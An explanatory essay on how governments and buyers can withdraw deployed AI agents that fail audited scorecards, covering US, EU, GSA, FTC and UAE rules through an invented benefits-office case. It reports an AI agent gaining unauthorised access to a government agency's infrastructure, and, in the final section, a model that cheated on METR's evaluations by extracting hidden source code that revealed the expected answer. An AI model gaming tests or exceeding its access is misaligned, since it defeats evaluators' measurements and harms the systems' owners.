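# Withdrawing AI agents that fail audited performance scorecards: how the sanction works and where it fails

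## What it means to withdraw an AI agent for poor performance

Withdrawal for poor performance is a sanction against an AI agent that is already in use. Someone measures the agent against fixed requirements, and an independent checker confirms the measurements. If the agent falls short, an authorized person ends its permission to operate. An AI agent here means software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools, accounts or other computer systems, with limited human direction. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a move from tools that answer questions to systems that pursue goals with more autonomy. The group's members, who come from several governments, think that capabilities are growing faster than the arrangements for governing them. The sanction could also apply to agents used by a bank or an airline, but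 public services are the clearest case because a person who claims a benefit cannot take the claim to a competitor.

### From a quarterly score to an order to stop

Suppose a regional benefits office uses an agent to process 40,000 housing support claims a quarter. The agent reads each application, compares it with income records, writes to claimants for missing documents, and then approves the claim, refuses it or refers it to a caseworker. The software company that developed the agent and supplies it under contract is the provider, and the office is the deployer because it put the agent to work and is responsible for its use.

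The contract contains a scorecard, a fixed set of measures that the office uses to judge the agent every quarter. Each measure has a required level, called the pass mark. One measure counts serious errors, which the scorecard defines in advance as errors that cause an eligible person to lose at least a month's support. This measure is a knock-out criterion, meaning that good results on other measures cannot offset a failure on it.

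The provider reports passing scores for three quarters. Nobody checks the first two reports, but the region's public audit body audits the third. An audit is a check, by someone who does not gain from the result, that the scores are true and that whoever produced them followed the rules. The auditor draws 2,000 claims at random from the office's own records and has caseworkers decide each one without seeing what the agent decided.

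| Measure, third quarter | Required level | Provider's report | Auditor's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | at least 95% | 95.9% | 95.2% |
| Serious errors per 1,000 claims (knock-out) | at most 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Share of difficult cases that the agent referred to a caseworker | at least 90% | 92% | 91% |
| Median time to a decision | at most 5 working days | 1 day | 1 day |

The provider did not make up its figures, but it counted a refusal as an error only when the claimant appealed and won, and most people the agent wrongly refused never appealed. The required level allows 200 serious errors a quarter. The provider's figure implies 160, and the auditor's implies 440.

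The office first limits what the agent may do. It can still approve claims, but a caseworker must confirm every refusal. Two weeks later, the office finds that caseworkers short of time are confirming most refusals without reading them, so it suspends the agent. It states in writing that the agent may resume if a fresh sample shows no more than 5 serious errors per 1,000 claims. The provider changes the software and runs it on copies of new claims while caseworkers make the real decisions. The auditor finds 18 serious errors in another sample of 2,000 claims, or 9 per 1,000. The head of the office then signs an order that ends the agent's permission to decide housing claims.

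### Suspension, withdrawal and decommissioning

Withdrawal ends an AI agent's permission to operate in a particular use, and restoring it requires a new decision. A suspension is temporary, and the agent resumes operating once it meets stated conditions. A withdrawn agent may well remain in use elsewhere. For example, an agent withdrawn from handling housing claims in one region might still book appointments for the benefits office and handle housing claims in two neighbouring regions.

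Decommissioning is the technical work after withdrawal: revoking the agent's access to the income records, stopping its unfinished tasks, and keeping or deleting its records and data. The Australian Government tells its agencies to deal with each agent's running processes, memory, tools and logs. If nobody cancels the letters in its queue, an agent could still be writing to claimants the day after the office signs the withdrawal order.

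The EU AI Act uses some of these words differently. In *Article 3*, "withdrawal" means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, while "recall" includes taking out of service a system that deployers already have. The benefits office's order is therefore closer to a recall. The same article defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", so whoever writes down the purpose has considerable influence over what counts as good performance.

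### Other reasons for switching an agent off

An emergency stop responds to a single incident. If corrupted data led the agent to cancel 300 payments in an hour, the office should cut its access without waiting for the end of the quarter or for an auditor. Singapore's government released a framework for agentic AI in January 2026 that asks organisations to prepare ways of taking malfunctioning agents offline, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Agentic AI gets a rules framework*. Even an agent with excellent scores may need such a stop. Conversely, an agent can deserve withdrawal without causing a noticeable incident, for example if it makes 440 serious errors over three months, each in a separate, ordinary-looking letter.

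Commercial retirement happens when a provider replaces an old product or a customer no longer needs it. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2025) places decommissioning in a "Retire" phase for systems that are no longer needed, and asks for a controlled phase-out with transition plans if necessary. The technical steps can be identical to those after a failed audit. But retirement involves no finding against the agent, so it gives nobody a reason to reopen the agent's past decisions. After the failed audit, the benefits office has to ask what happened to the people its agent refused. The provider and the office therefore both have a motive to describe a failure as a retirement.

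A developer's decision not to release a model comes before any scoring or withdrawal. The developer acts on its own tests, when the model has no deployed record to score and no claimant depends on it. The decision may prevent more harm than any withdrawal could, but it is the developer's judgement of how its own product is likely to behave.

### Whom the sanction acts on

Withdrawal protects claimants by taking the agent off their claims, regardless of why it failed or who was at fault. How well this works depends on the fallback, meaning whatever does the work when the agent is off, such as staff, an older system or another agent. At 9 serious errors per 1,000 claims, the agent would harm 360 people a quarter. If caseworkers make 4 per 1,000, they would harm 160, so withdrawal would spare 200 people. But if the office has to rely on hurried temporary staff who make 12 per 1,000, withdrawal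 would harm 120 more people than keeping the agent.

Deterrence works differently, because the agent has no income or career to lose and an order sent to a benefits office does not retrain any software. Only the organisations behind the agent can respond to the threat. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state responsible for AI in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), similarly holds the institution that deployed an agent responsible when it harms a citizen, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services*.

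A provider has a financial reason to repair a faulty agent when *pL* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that an audit exposes the failure, *L* is the provider's loss if the office withdraws the agent, and *c* is the cost of finding and repairing the fault. Suppose that £6 million remains on the contract and a proper repair costs £900,000. If audits are so rare that the chance of exposure is one in ten, the expected loss is £600,000, and the provider does better to leave the fault alone. If the chance is one in two, the expected loss is £3 million, and the provider does better to repair it. This calculation leaves out reputation and conscience, both of which favour repair. It also assumes that the contract lets the customer measure the agent's performance and stop paying for it, terms the customer has to secure before signing. The law firm Hunton notes that US federal agencies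 must write regular monitoring of an AI system's performance into their contracts, and that they may use performance-based contracting.

The deployer is in a more awkward position because it chose the agent and saves money by using it. Withdrawing the agent means admitting a mistake and finding staff to do the work. A deployer that scores its own agent therefore has a reason to score it leniently.

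Deterrence can also reach further than protection. The order protects claimants in only one region. People in neighbouring regions benefit if the provider fixes the product for all its customers, or if their own offices learn of the result and act on it. This is the main argument for publishing the scores.

### How much of the mechanism exists

By November 2026 several governments had built parts of this mechanism, but none appears to both publish audited scores for its deployed agents and bind itself to withdraw those that fail. An obscure local rule or an unpublished contract might tie withdrawal to audited scores in this way. Two places come fairly close.

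Futian, a district of Shenzhen in southern China, has drafted rules on what it calls robot employees. Wei (2026), in *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0*, reported that in March the district introduced autonomous agents for community-level service centres that can divide up tasks, schedule them and make decisions. During the public consultation on the rules, one resident asked whether robot employees would lower the quality of service. The Futian District Human Resources Bureau (福田区人力资源局) replied that each department must regularly assess the service quality and results of the systems it uses, and that this assessment is the basis for continuing or stopping their use. The reply links performance to removal more directly than anything else on record, but departments assess the systems they themselves use, and the bureau mentioned neither a pass mark nor an outside audit.

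Unlike Futian's draft, New York law requires agencies to stop using a tool that fails on bias. Under *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 503*, a government agency "shall cease" using an automated decision-making tool if an impact assessment finds discriminatory or biased outcomes. The New York State Senate text of a parallel rule for state agencies uses almost the same words. Because the requirement depends on bias, it would not apply to an agent that wrongly refused people of every group at the same high rate. The rules are also not settled. Section 503 has a repeal date, and Byte Back reported amendments to the state's law on automated decisions less than two months after first reporting that the governor had signed it.

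Other governments link audits, scores and withdrawal less closely. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), Russell Vought, director of the US Office of Management and Budget, told federal agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but he didn't define that level numerically or ask for a published score. Gulf News reported that the UAE requires every federal agent to connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions for continuous audit, but mentioned no score at which an agent must stop. According to the Dubai Media Office, continuous performance assessment is to guide the phased introduction of agents across UAE ministries, so a poor result could simply mean a slower rollout rather than withdrawal. The EU AI Act defines a monitoring system that providers use to check whether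 a product already in use needs correcting.

*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) proposes thresholds of declining performance that would determine when a government must review a system, update it or temporarily shut it down.

### What the sanction needs

Someone must have the authority to order the withdrawal, even if the officials who bought the agent object. In the invented case, the contract gave that power to the head of the office. If that person had been the agent's main promoter, they might have ignored the auditor's figures.

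The measures must capture what people need from the service. Georgetown University's Beeck Center argues, in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (2026), that a system which catches more fraud but wrongly cuts off eligible people has failed. Amy Gleason, who heads the U.S. DOGE Service, a federal technology unit, wants measures of whether a service completes real tasks, handles exceptions and calls in a human when it should, according to MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*. Santoro raises a harder objection, which is that many bad outcomes occur when a system works exactly as its designers intended. A scorecard that repeats the designers' objectives would give such a system full marks. The benefits office caught the problem with its agent because one measure was based on claimants' losses, and only after an auditor had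 looked beyond the appeals.

A trustworthy audit depends on records that the provider does not control. McMullen, in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, describes how an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to infrastructure behind a statistics portal of Services Australia, a government agency. The agency learned of it in September, from OpenAI. McMullen runs a company with an interest in the subject. The incident was an intrusion rather than a poor score, but an auditor who has only the provider's account of events depends on the provider in much the same way.

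The threshold must be fair to the provider as well as to the public. In a sample of 2,000 claims, the limit of 5 per 1,000 allows 10 serious errors. The agent clearly failed with 22, but a result of 11 would have exceeded the limit by only one, which might have been bad luck. The order must also stop the agent in practice. McMullen asks that an official be able to revoke the agent's authority in one place, and that every connected system then reject it immediately.

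The last condition, a fallback, may be the hardest to maintain because organizations usually buy agents to employ fewer people. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. A department without the staff to check an agent's work is unlikely to have the staff to take that work back, so its managers will have a strong reason to interpret a failing score leniently.

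## Who has the power to order a withdrawal

Managers who lack the staff to take work back from an agent have a reason to keep it running, so others may need to stop it. The deployer, the customer that pays for the agent, a regulator, the provider and a court all have some power to do this. The deployer and the customer are the same body in the invented benefits office, but they are often separate in larger governments, where a central purchasing agency negotiates the contract and other departments use the agent.

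| Decider | Source of its power | What it can see | How fast it can act | What it stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Control of its own accounts and operations | Cases, complaints and staffing, but often not the software | The same day | Savings, and the standing of whoever chose the agent |
| Customer | The contract | Whatever the contract lets it inspect | Days, if the contract allows suspension | Money already spent, and a supplier that may be hard to replace |
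| Regulator | Legislation | Complaints, incident reports and records it demands | Weeks to years | Little from this agent, though it risks criticism for acting late or wrongly |
| Provider | Control of the software | The software and often its logs, but seldom what happened to claimants | The same day | Revenue and the confidence of other customers |
| Court | Laws on public decisions and private rights | Evidence that the parties bring | Months or years, or sooner in urgent cases | Nothing from the agent itself |

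The invented office receives about 3,080 housing claims a week. The agent makes 11 serious errors per 1,000 claims and experienced caseworkers make 4, so each week of delay in withdrawing the agent harms about 22 more people than caseworkers would. About 65 more people would be harmed if a regulator took three weeks to act, and about 2,240 more if a lawsuit took two years. These figures assume that enough experienced caseworkers are available from the first day.

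The provider can stop a faulty agent for every customer at once, which no single office can do. But it would lose revenue from all of those customers, and it may not know how their claimants are faring.

### The US federal rule

Vought's 2025 memorandum to US federal agencies, known as M-25-21, leaves the decision to withdraw an AI system with the agency that uses it. Its strictest requirements cover only "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as a person's civil rights, health, and access to housing or critical government services. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding applications for critical federal benefits and detecting fraud against government services. A federal version of the housing agent would therefore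 almost certainly qualify.

AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so a caseworker's signature does not take a system out of this category. An agency can still argue that the system's output is only a minor input to the decision. If a use is on the list of those presumed to be high-impact, an official who wants to remove it from the category must document the reasons and notify the agency's Chief AI Officer, the senior official responsible for its AI policy.

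Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document seven minimum practices for each high-impact use. They must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor performance, train operators and provide suitable human oversight. They must also offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and give users and the public a way to send feedback. If a use does not comply, "the agency must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems.

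The Chief AI Officer can also waive one or more of the practices for a particular system, but must explain in writing why following them would make people's safety or rights less protected overall, or would unacceptably hold up essential work. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issued the memorandum. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as law and government policy allow.

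These rules make it harder to hide a waiver, but everyone who decides works for the agency. Under the memorandum, the Chief AI Officer must promote AI adoption as well as oversee compliance. According to MeriTalk, a White House fact sheet described these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The person who reviews the impact assessment must not have helped develop the system, but also works for the agency. Vought encourages agencies to let officials accountable for a programme's results accept the risk of using AI in it. Such officials know the service well, but they may also have promised that the AI would save money. OMB can ask for evidence of compliance, but the memorandum contains no procedure for OMB to order an agency to stop using a system.

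### What agencies reported after the deadline

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, and several said they had stopped systems. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet federal standards, and NASA said it had removed its non-compliant uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The State Department retired one high-impact use that had been in a pilot, but a spokesperson said it had decommissioned nothing.

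No agency reported stopping a system because its measured performance was too low, and some uses continued without meeting all the requirements. NASA's only high-impact use had not completed an independent review, and its monitoring rules were still in development. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements either. Read literally, the memorandum required both agencies to discontinue these uses or obtain waivers for the missing practices. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories.

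An agency can also remove the duty to stop by changing a system's label. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot tools as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may be sensible, since a tool that helps staff draft emails is rarely the basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the agency that wants to keep the system also chooses its label, and the share of uses labelled high-impact varies widely between agencies. In the inventory examined in FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, the Department of Health and Human Services labelled only two of nearly 450 uses high-impact, compared with 59% at Veterans Affairs. The health department had also dropped the stricter label from a project that analyses data on the parents and guardians of children separated from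 their families.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants was probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But pre-employment screening is on Vought's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The two positions are compatible if the AI's output is not a principal basis for the hiring decision, but someone would have to check how recruiters use it.

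Agencies seem to have used waivers much less than reclassification. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It removed the requirement for independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The laboratory's inventory entry did not classify the tool as high-impact, so this single case is weak evidence of how agencies would treat a failing benefits agent.

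Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, and roughly 9% of them, more than 300 systems, had been retired, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That figure doesn't show how many systems were retired because they failed, since it also includes finished projects and products that agencies replaced.

### The EU's powers and their dates

The EU AI Act divides the power to stop a system between companies and public authorities. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider its high-risk system non-compliant must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also tell the provider or distributor and the national authority.

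Article 79 covers national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products comply with EU law. An authority with sufficient reason to believe that an AI system presents such a risk must evaluate whether it complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority requires the responsible company or deployer to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of up to 15 working days. If the response is inadequate, the authority can restrict or withdraw the system itself. The 15 days begin only after the evaluation, for which the article sets no deadline. If an authority spent three months investigating the housing agent, the agent would harm about 280 more people before the 15 days began.

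Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. But developers build many different agents on such a model, so withdrawing it could disable hundreds that work well along with the one that fails. This makes the power ill-suited to dealing with a poor score in one benefits office.

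Only some of these powers are available now. Articles 79 and 93 have applied since August 2026, but EU legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include Articles 20 and 26. The postponed duties begin on December 2, 2027, for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk because of their use, including those that decide on public benefits. They begin on August 2, 2028, for AI built into products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, an authority investigating a benefits agent can check it against the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules, but not against the requirements on accuracy or human oversight. An agent whose only fault is getting many claims wrong might therefore pass the evaluation.

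### When a low score would be enough

Neither the US memorandum nor the EU AI Act makes a failed scorecard sufficient grounds for withdrawal. In the US, an agency's duty to stop using an agent depends on whether it has followed the seven practices, none of which sets a minimum score. An agency could test and monitor the housing agent, train its caseworkers, hear appeals and publish all the required documents while the agent made 11 serious errors per 1,000 claims. The instruction to plan for discontinuing poorly performing AI is closer to the sanction, but each agency decides what counts as poor performance.

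An agency could make its own impact assessment more demanding. Vought requires the assessment to compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process and support it with specific metrics or qualitative analysis. If the agency writes that caseworkers make 4 serious errors per 1,000 claims and that the agent must do no worse, an agent that makes 11 per 1,000 contradicts the agency's own reason for using it. The official who accepted the risk could still decide that lower costs justify the extra errors.

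The EU rules offer a similar route once the high-risk duties apply. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. An audited result below the stated level would be good evidence of non-compliance. But the provider chooses that level. If the housing agent's provider had stated that 95% of decisions would be correct, the agent's audited result of 95.2% would meet the stated level despite 440 serious errors in a quarter.

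The authority could then argue that the agent presents a risk. The test in EU product law is whether potential harm exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. There would be a strong case against an agent that wrongly refuses support nearly three times as often as caseworkers, but the law sets no number at which the harm becomes unacceptable. A low score for speed would be harder to use, unless the delays were so long that people lost their homes. A buyer that wants a particular score to lead to a known consequence therefore has to put both in the contract.

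### Ending the contract

A contract can let the customer stop using an agent because it failed the scorecard, without proof that the agent is dangerous or unlawful. The clause has to define each measure precisely. In the invented case, the provider counted errors only when claimants won appeals, and a vague definition would have let it insist that its figures were correct. The customer also needs the right to have its own auditor sample cases and inspect logs, or it must rely on the provider's report.

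The contract needs separate clauses for suspension and termination. The suspension clause should let the customer stop using and paying for the agent while the parties dispute the result. Otherwise the benefits office would pay for both the idle agent and the caseworkers doing its work. If the failure is confirmed, the termination clause should require the provider to return the office's data, help the office change systems and pay a stated share of the cost. US federal agencies can usually end a contract "for convenience", without proving fault, but may then owe the contractor for completed work and some of its closing costs.

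In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, introduced a contract clause with several of these terms. It covers systems based on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most current agents. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, lists agentic systems among those covered and notes that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. The clause applied to new GSA solicitations from October 19. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

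The clause gives the government the right to "suspend use of the LLM at any time", as quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A June draft had allowed suspension until the contractor dealt with performance problems. The final wording is broader because the government no longer has to identify a performance problem first. The government can also run its own automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", so an agency need not depend on the provider's scores. But the quoted terms don't require the agency to run a test, publish the result or suspend an agent that does badly.

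Other terms help a customer notice a problem. A contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that significantly worsens performance, truthfulness, bias or safeguards. MeriTalk reports that the contractor must also make available a summary of the steps the system records, if the system works in intermediate steps. An auditor could see from this summary, for example, that the housing agent never opened a claimant's latest payslip, although the summary need not explain why.

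For terminations for cause, GSA capped the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. If an agency ends a $4 million order for cause and spends $1.3 million on decommissioning, the contractor owes at most $1 million and the agency pays at least $300,000. The June draft also required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It is reasonable for a provider to ask for that chance, as long as the agency can suspend the agent in the meantime.

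Some contractors think that the rules hold the wrong company responsible. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the software company Palantir objected to answering for AI models that it offers through its platform but does not control. For example, if a model developer releases an update that doubles the housing agent's serious errors, the company that sold the agent may have changed nothing. Under the final clause, contractors remain responsible even when they do not control the underlying model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). That seems right for withdrawal, since the claimants are harmed either way and the office has no contract with the model's developer. The seller can protect itself by negotiating similar terms with its own supplier, although a small company may struggle to get them.

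The financial threat can also be too small to matter. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, wants agencies to suspend the contracts of providers whose models do not meet federal requirements, and to cancel them if the providers cannot comply. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, also notes that xAI agreed to supply its Grok model for 42 cents per agency over 18 months. Losing 42 cents gives a provider no reason to pay for repairs, and a 25% cap on an order of that size would be about 10 cents. The provider might still care about its reputation or later, larger contracts, but at such prices ending the contract protects the public mainly by removing the system.

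An unrestricted power to suspend also has risks. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that the electronic rights lawyer Corynne McSherry fears officials could use "ideological content" as a pretext for rejecting companies whose output they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, considers the final clause less open to political abuse than earlier drafts, but thinks officials could still pressure vendors. Publishing the measures and pass marks in advance would make an unfair suspension easier to recognise.

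### Orders from a consumer regulator or a court

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, has sometimes ordered companies to stop using AI. In December 2023 it announced a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's system had produced thousands of false matches with suspected shoplifters, and that the company had failed to test or monitor its accuracy. The settlement also required Rite Aid to discontinue any similar biometric system if it could not control the risks. The order is an unusually close precedent because it dealt with errors in a deployed system. But Rite Aid had already stopped using the technology in 2020, so the order only prevented its return.

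In 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI-based weapons scanners to schools, of exaggerating what the scanners could detect. The settlement required Evolv to let certain schools cancel their contracts, a right the contracts had not given them. A year later, in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the FTC set aside an order that had stopped Rytr, an AI writing company, from selling a service for generating customer reviews. A regulator that is independent of the company it regulates may still change its enforcement after an election.

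The FTC could use its authority over companies to pursue a provider that lied about the housing agent's accuracy. That authority would be of little use against a government benefits office that knew the true error rate and kept the agent anyway. Vought's memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who took the office to court would have to rely on other law, such as the right to a fair procedure.

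Courts can end a system that officials want to keep. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for identifying people at higher risk of benefit fraud. The judges found that the legislation interfered too much with private life and was not transparent enough. The case took almost two years, and the judges did not rule on whether SyRI met a performance target. Courts also can't act until someone brings a case. Most people whom the housing agent wrongly refused never even appealed, so a court might not hear about them until an auditor published the figures.

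### Monitoring agents while rewarding adoption

The UAE's control tower lets the government observe its agents more closely than most customers or regulators can. People and AI systems audit the tower's logs to check that agents stay within their authority, according to Gulf News' *Every federal AI agent will be monitored*. An agent can stay within its authority and still do poor work, so the logs need to be used to measure quality too.

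The government also wants to shift half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, ministers, directors general and government entities will be assessed partly on their ability to adopt the technology and how quickly they implement the new standards. A minister who withdraws a failing agent may therefore lower their own assessment, because the withdrawal can look like slow progress even if it is honest and best for the public.

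Minister Omar Al Olama has said that officials mapped government services and are not considering agents for the roughly 30% where mistakes carry more risk than the government would accept. He also called decisions that affect a person's livelihood a red line. If the percentages count services in the same way, five in every seven of the remaining services must adopt agents to meet the 50% target. Each withdrawal would then require the government to find another suitable service or miss the target.

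The conflict does not prove that any UAE official has kept a bad agent in use. Al Olama says the government judges success by improvements in people's quality of life, so a minister might be rewarded for stopping an agent that made life worse. The government could make that incentive explicit by crediting withdrawals that follow an audit and excluding failing agents from the adoption total. It could also let the control tower's staff suspend an agent without the ministry's consent, if those staff had no adoption targets of their own.

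### An independent decider or the people who run the service

The strongest reason to leave the decision with the deployer is that stopping an agent can also hurt people. A regulator might order the withdrawal of the repaired housing agent because it makes 9 serious errors per 1,000 claims against a limit of 5, while the head of the office might know that the only available replacements are temporary staff who make 12. Service managers also know which cases they can safely leave with the agent, and they can act before an outsider has read the file.

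But the same knowledge lets managers make excuses that are hard to check. They can say that the replacement staff would be worse without measuring their errors, or give the system a less demanding label. The federal reports from 2026 show systems continuing with required checks unfinished, though they do not show that agencies did this dishonestly. An independent decision-maker has less to gain from keeping the agent and can compare several offices that use the same product. However, it could be too quick to stop agents, because the public may blame it when an agent harms someone but not for the long queues after a withdrawal.

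Much of the argument for independence is about measuring performance, which is easier to separate from the service than the power to order a withdrawal is. Hickok interviewed more than 20 public procurement professionals, and all of them agreed that AI evaluations should be independent. This supports using an outside auditor, but leaves open whether that auditor should also be able to close part of a benefits service.

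A workable compromise would let the head of the office suspend the agent at any time. If the auditor confirmed a failure on the serious-error measure, the agent would be suspended automatically unless an independent official approved a short exception. To get one, the office would have to publish its reasons and provide evidence about the alternative to the agent. In the example, the office could show the sample in which temporary staff made 12 serious errors per 1,000 claims, and ask to keep the agent for three months while it trained permanent caseworkers. The official could agree on condition that a trained caseworker checked every refusal.

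## Choosing what the scorecard measures

If one failed measure can suspend an agent automatically, the provider has good reason to dispute how the office defined that measure. If the benefits office writes a stricter scorecard for a replacement agent, it has to decide which claims count, what makes a decision wrong, what else to measure and how to combine the results. It has to publish these choices before the first claim arrives.

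### The task and the claims that count

The task should run from when an application arrives until the claimant receives a decision, including any letters that ask for documents. If the office scored only final decisions, a confusing letter that led an eligible person to give up would never count as a mistake.

The office must also state exactly which system it is scoring. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes assessing each deployment separately instead of relying on tests of the product or of the AI model inside it. A deployment includes the model version, the software settings, the tools, the access rights and the environment in which the agent runs. Under this approach, a provider can't rely on good results from a neighbouring region, where the same agent may have better access to income records. The approach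 also protects the provider, because if the office cuts the agent's access to payroll data halfway through a quarter, it shouldn't combine the results from before and after in one score.

The count should include every claim that arrives during the quarter, even if the agent hands it to staff, leaves it undecided or closes it because the claimant stopped replying. Suppose 6,000 of the quarter's 40,000 claims arrive with documents missing. The replacement agent decides 21% of these wrongly, and 3% of the other 34,000. It makes 2,280 mistakes, so 94.3% of its decisions are correct and it misses the required 95%. If the provider persuades the office to leave out incomplete claims, on the grounds that the claimants caused the problem, the score rises to 97% and the agent passes.

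### What existing benchmarks leave out

The office might hope to avoid this work by using a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks with a scoring method. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues looked for one that would suit a public body, using six criteria drawn from research on public administration and automation. The tasks should depend on one another as they do in a real process, be realistic, and be specific to the public sector. The benchmark should also report overall performance, cost and fairness, meaning how results differ between groups of people.

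Researchers collected more than 1,300 papers and used a language model to sort them. Of 640 benchmarks, 518 tested agents, and 308 of those used realistic tasks. Of the 308, 94 also followed a connected process, and eight of those were specific to the public sector. None of the eight reported both cost and fairness. Among all 518 agent benchmarks, 20.7% reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and one reported both.

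The language model's labels did not always match those the researchers gave a sample of papers by hand. The model labelled 27% of the papers as process-based, compared with the researchers' 9%, but only 15% as specific to the public sector, compared with their 24%. The team may therefore have missed a few public-sector benchmarks. The finding that no benchmark met every criterion is more reliable, because so few of any kind reported both cost and fairness. The eight that came closest covered courts, climate finance, logistics and security, so none would have been much use to the office for housing claims.

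*HoosierHelp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that refer people to social services, is closer to the office's work. Its developers ran seven models on the same 240 cases, with another model playing the client. They checked whether each agent recommended the right services and whether its searches included all the client's requirements. Every model did substantially better on the recommendations than on the requirements. An agent might, for example, find the right shelter even though its search left out the client's lack of an identity document. Similarly, the housing agent could correctly refuse a claim because the income is too high but record the wrong number of children. The auditor should therefore check the facts the agent recorded as well as its decision, since the same mistake could make the next family lose its support.

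The scorecard should use the office's own claims, because a provider facing withdrawal could fairly object to a score based on somebody else's tasks. A benchmark can still help the office choose between agents before it buys one.

### Correct decisions and serious errors

A decision is correct if it matches the one that trained caseworkers reach under the housing rules, using the documents the agent had at the time. Two caseworkers should decide each sampled claim separately, with a third settling disagreements. Where the rules allow more than one outcome, the office should accept any of them. Otherwise the provider could argue that the auditor had marked a lawful decision as wrong because a caseworker preferred a different one.

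The new definition of a serious error should stop the provider from counting only successful appeals: "An eligible person loses at least one month's support because of the agent's decision, letter or delay, whether or not the person appeals and whether or not a member of staff approved the decision." Without the last condition, the agent's error would count as the caseworker's if the caseworker signed a refusal without reading it.

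The provider may reply that people make mistakes too. The office can answer only if it has measured its caseworkers on similar claims, using the same definition of a serious error. In the invented office, caseworkers make 4 serious errors per 1,000 claims, so a limit of 5 looks demanding but achievable.

The office also needs to decide how to count a good result that the agent obtained by breaking the rules. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this question in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

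GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating, even though the model's work was the same in each case. Counting them as failures, as METR normally does, gave about 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave about 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind that company's Claude Mythos. The highest would have put it far ahead of Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of at least 16 hours according to The Decoder.

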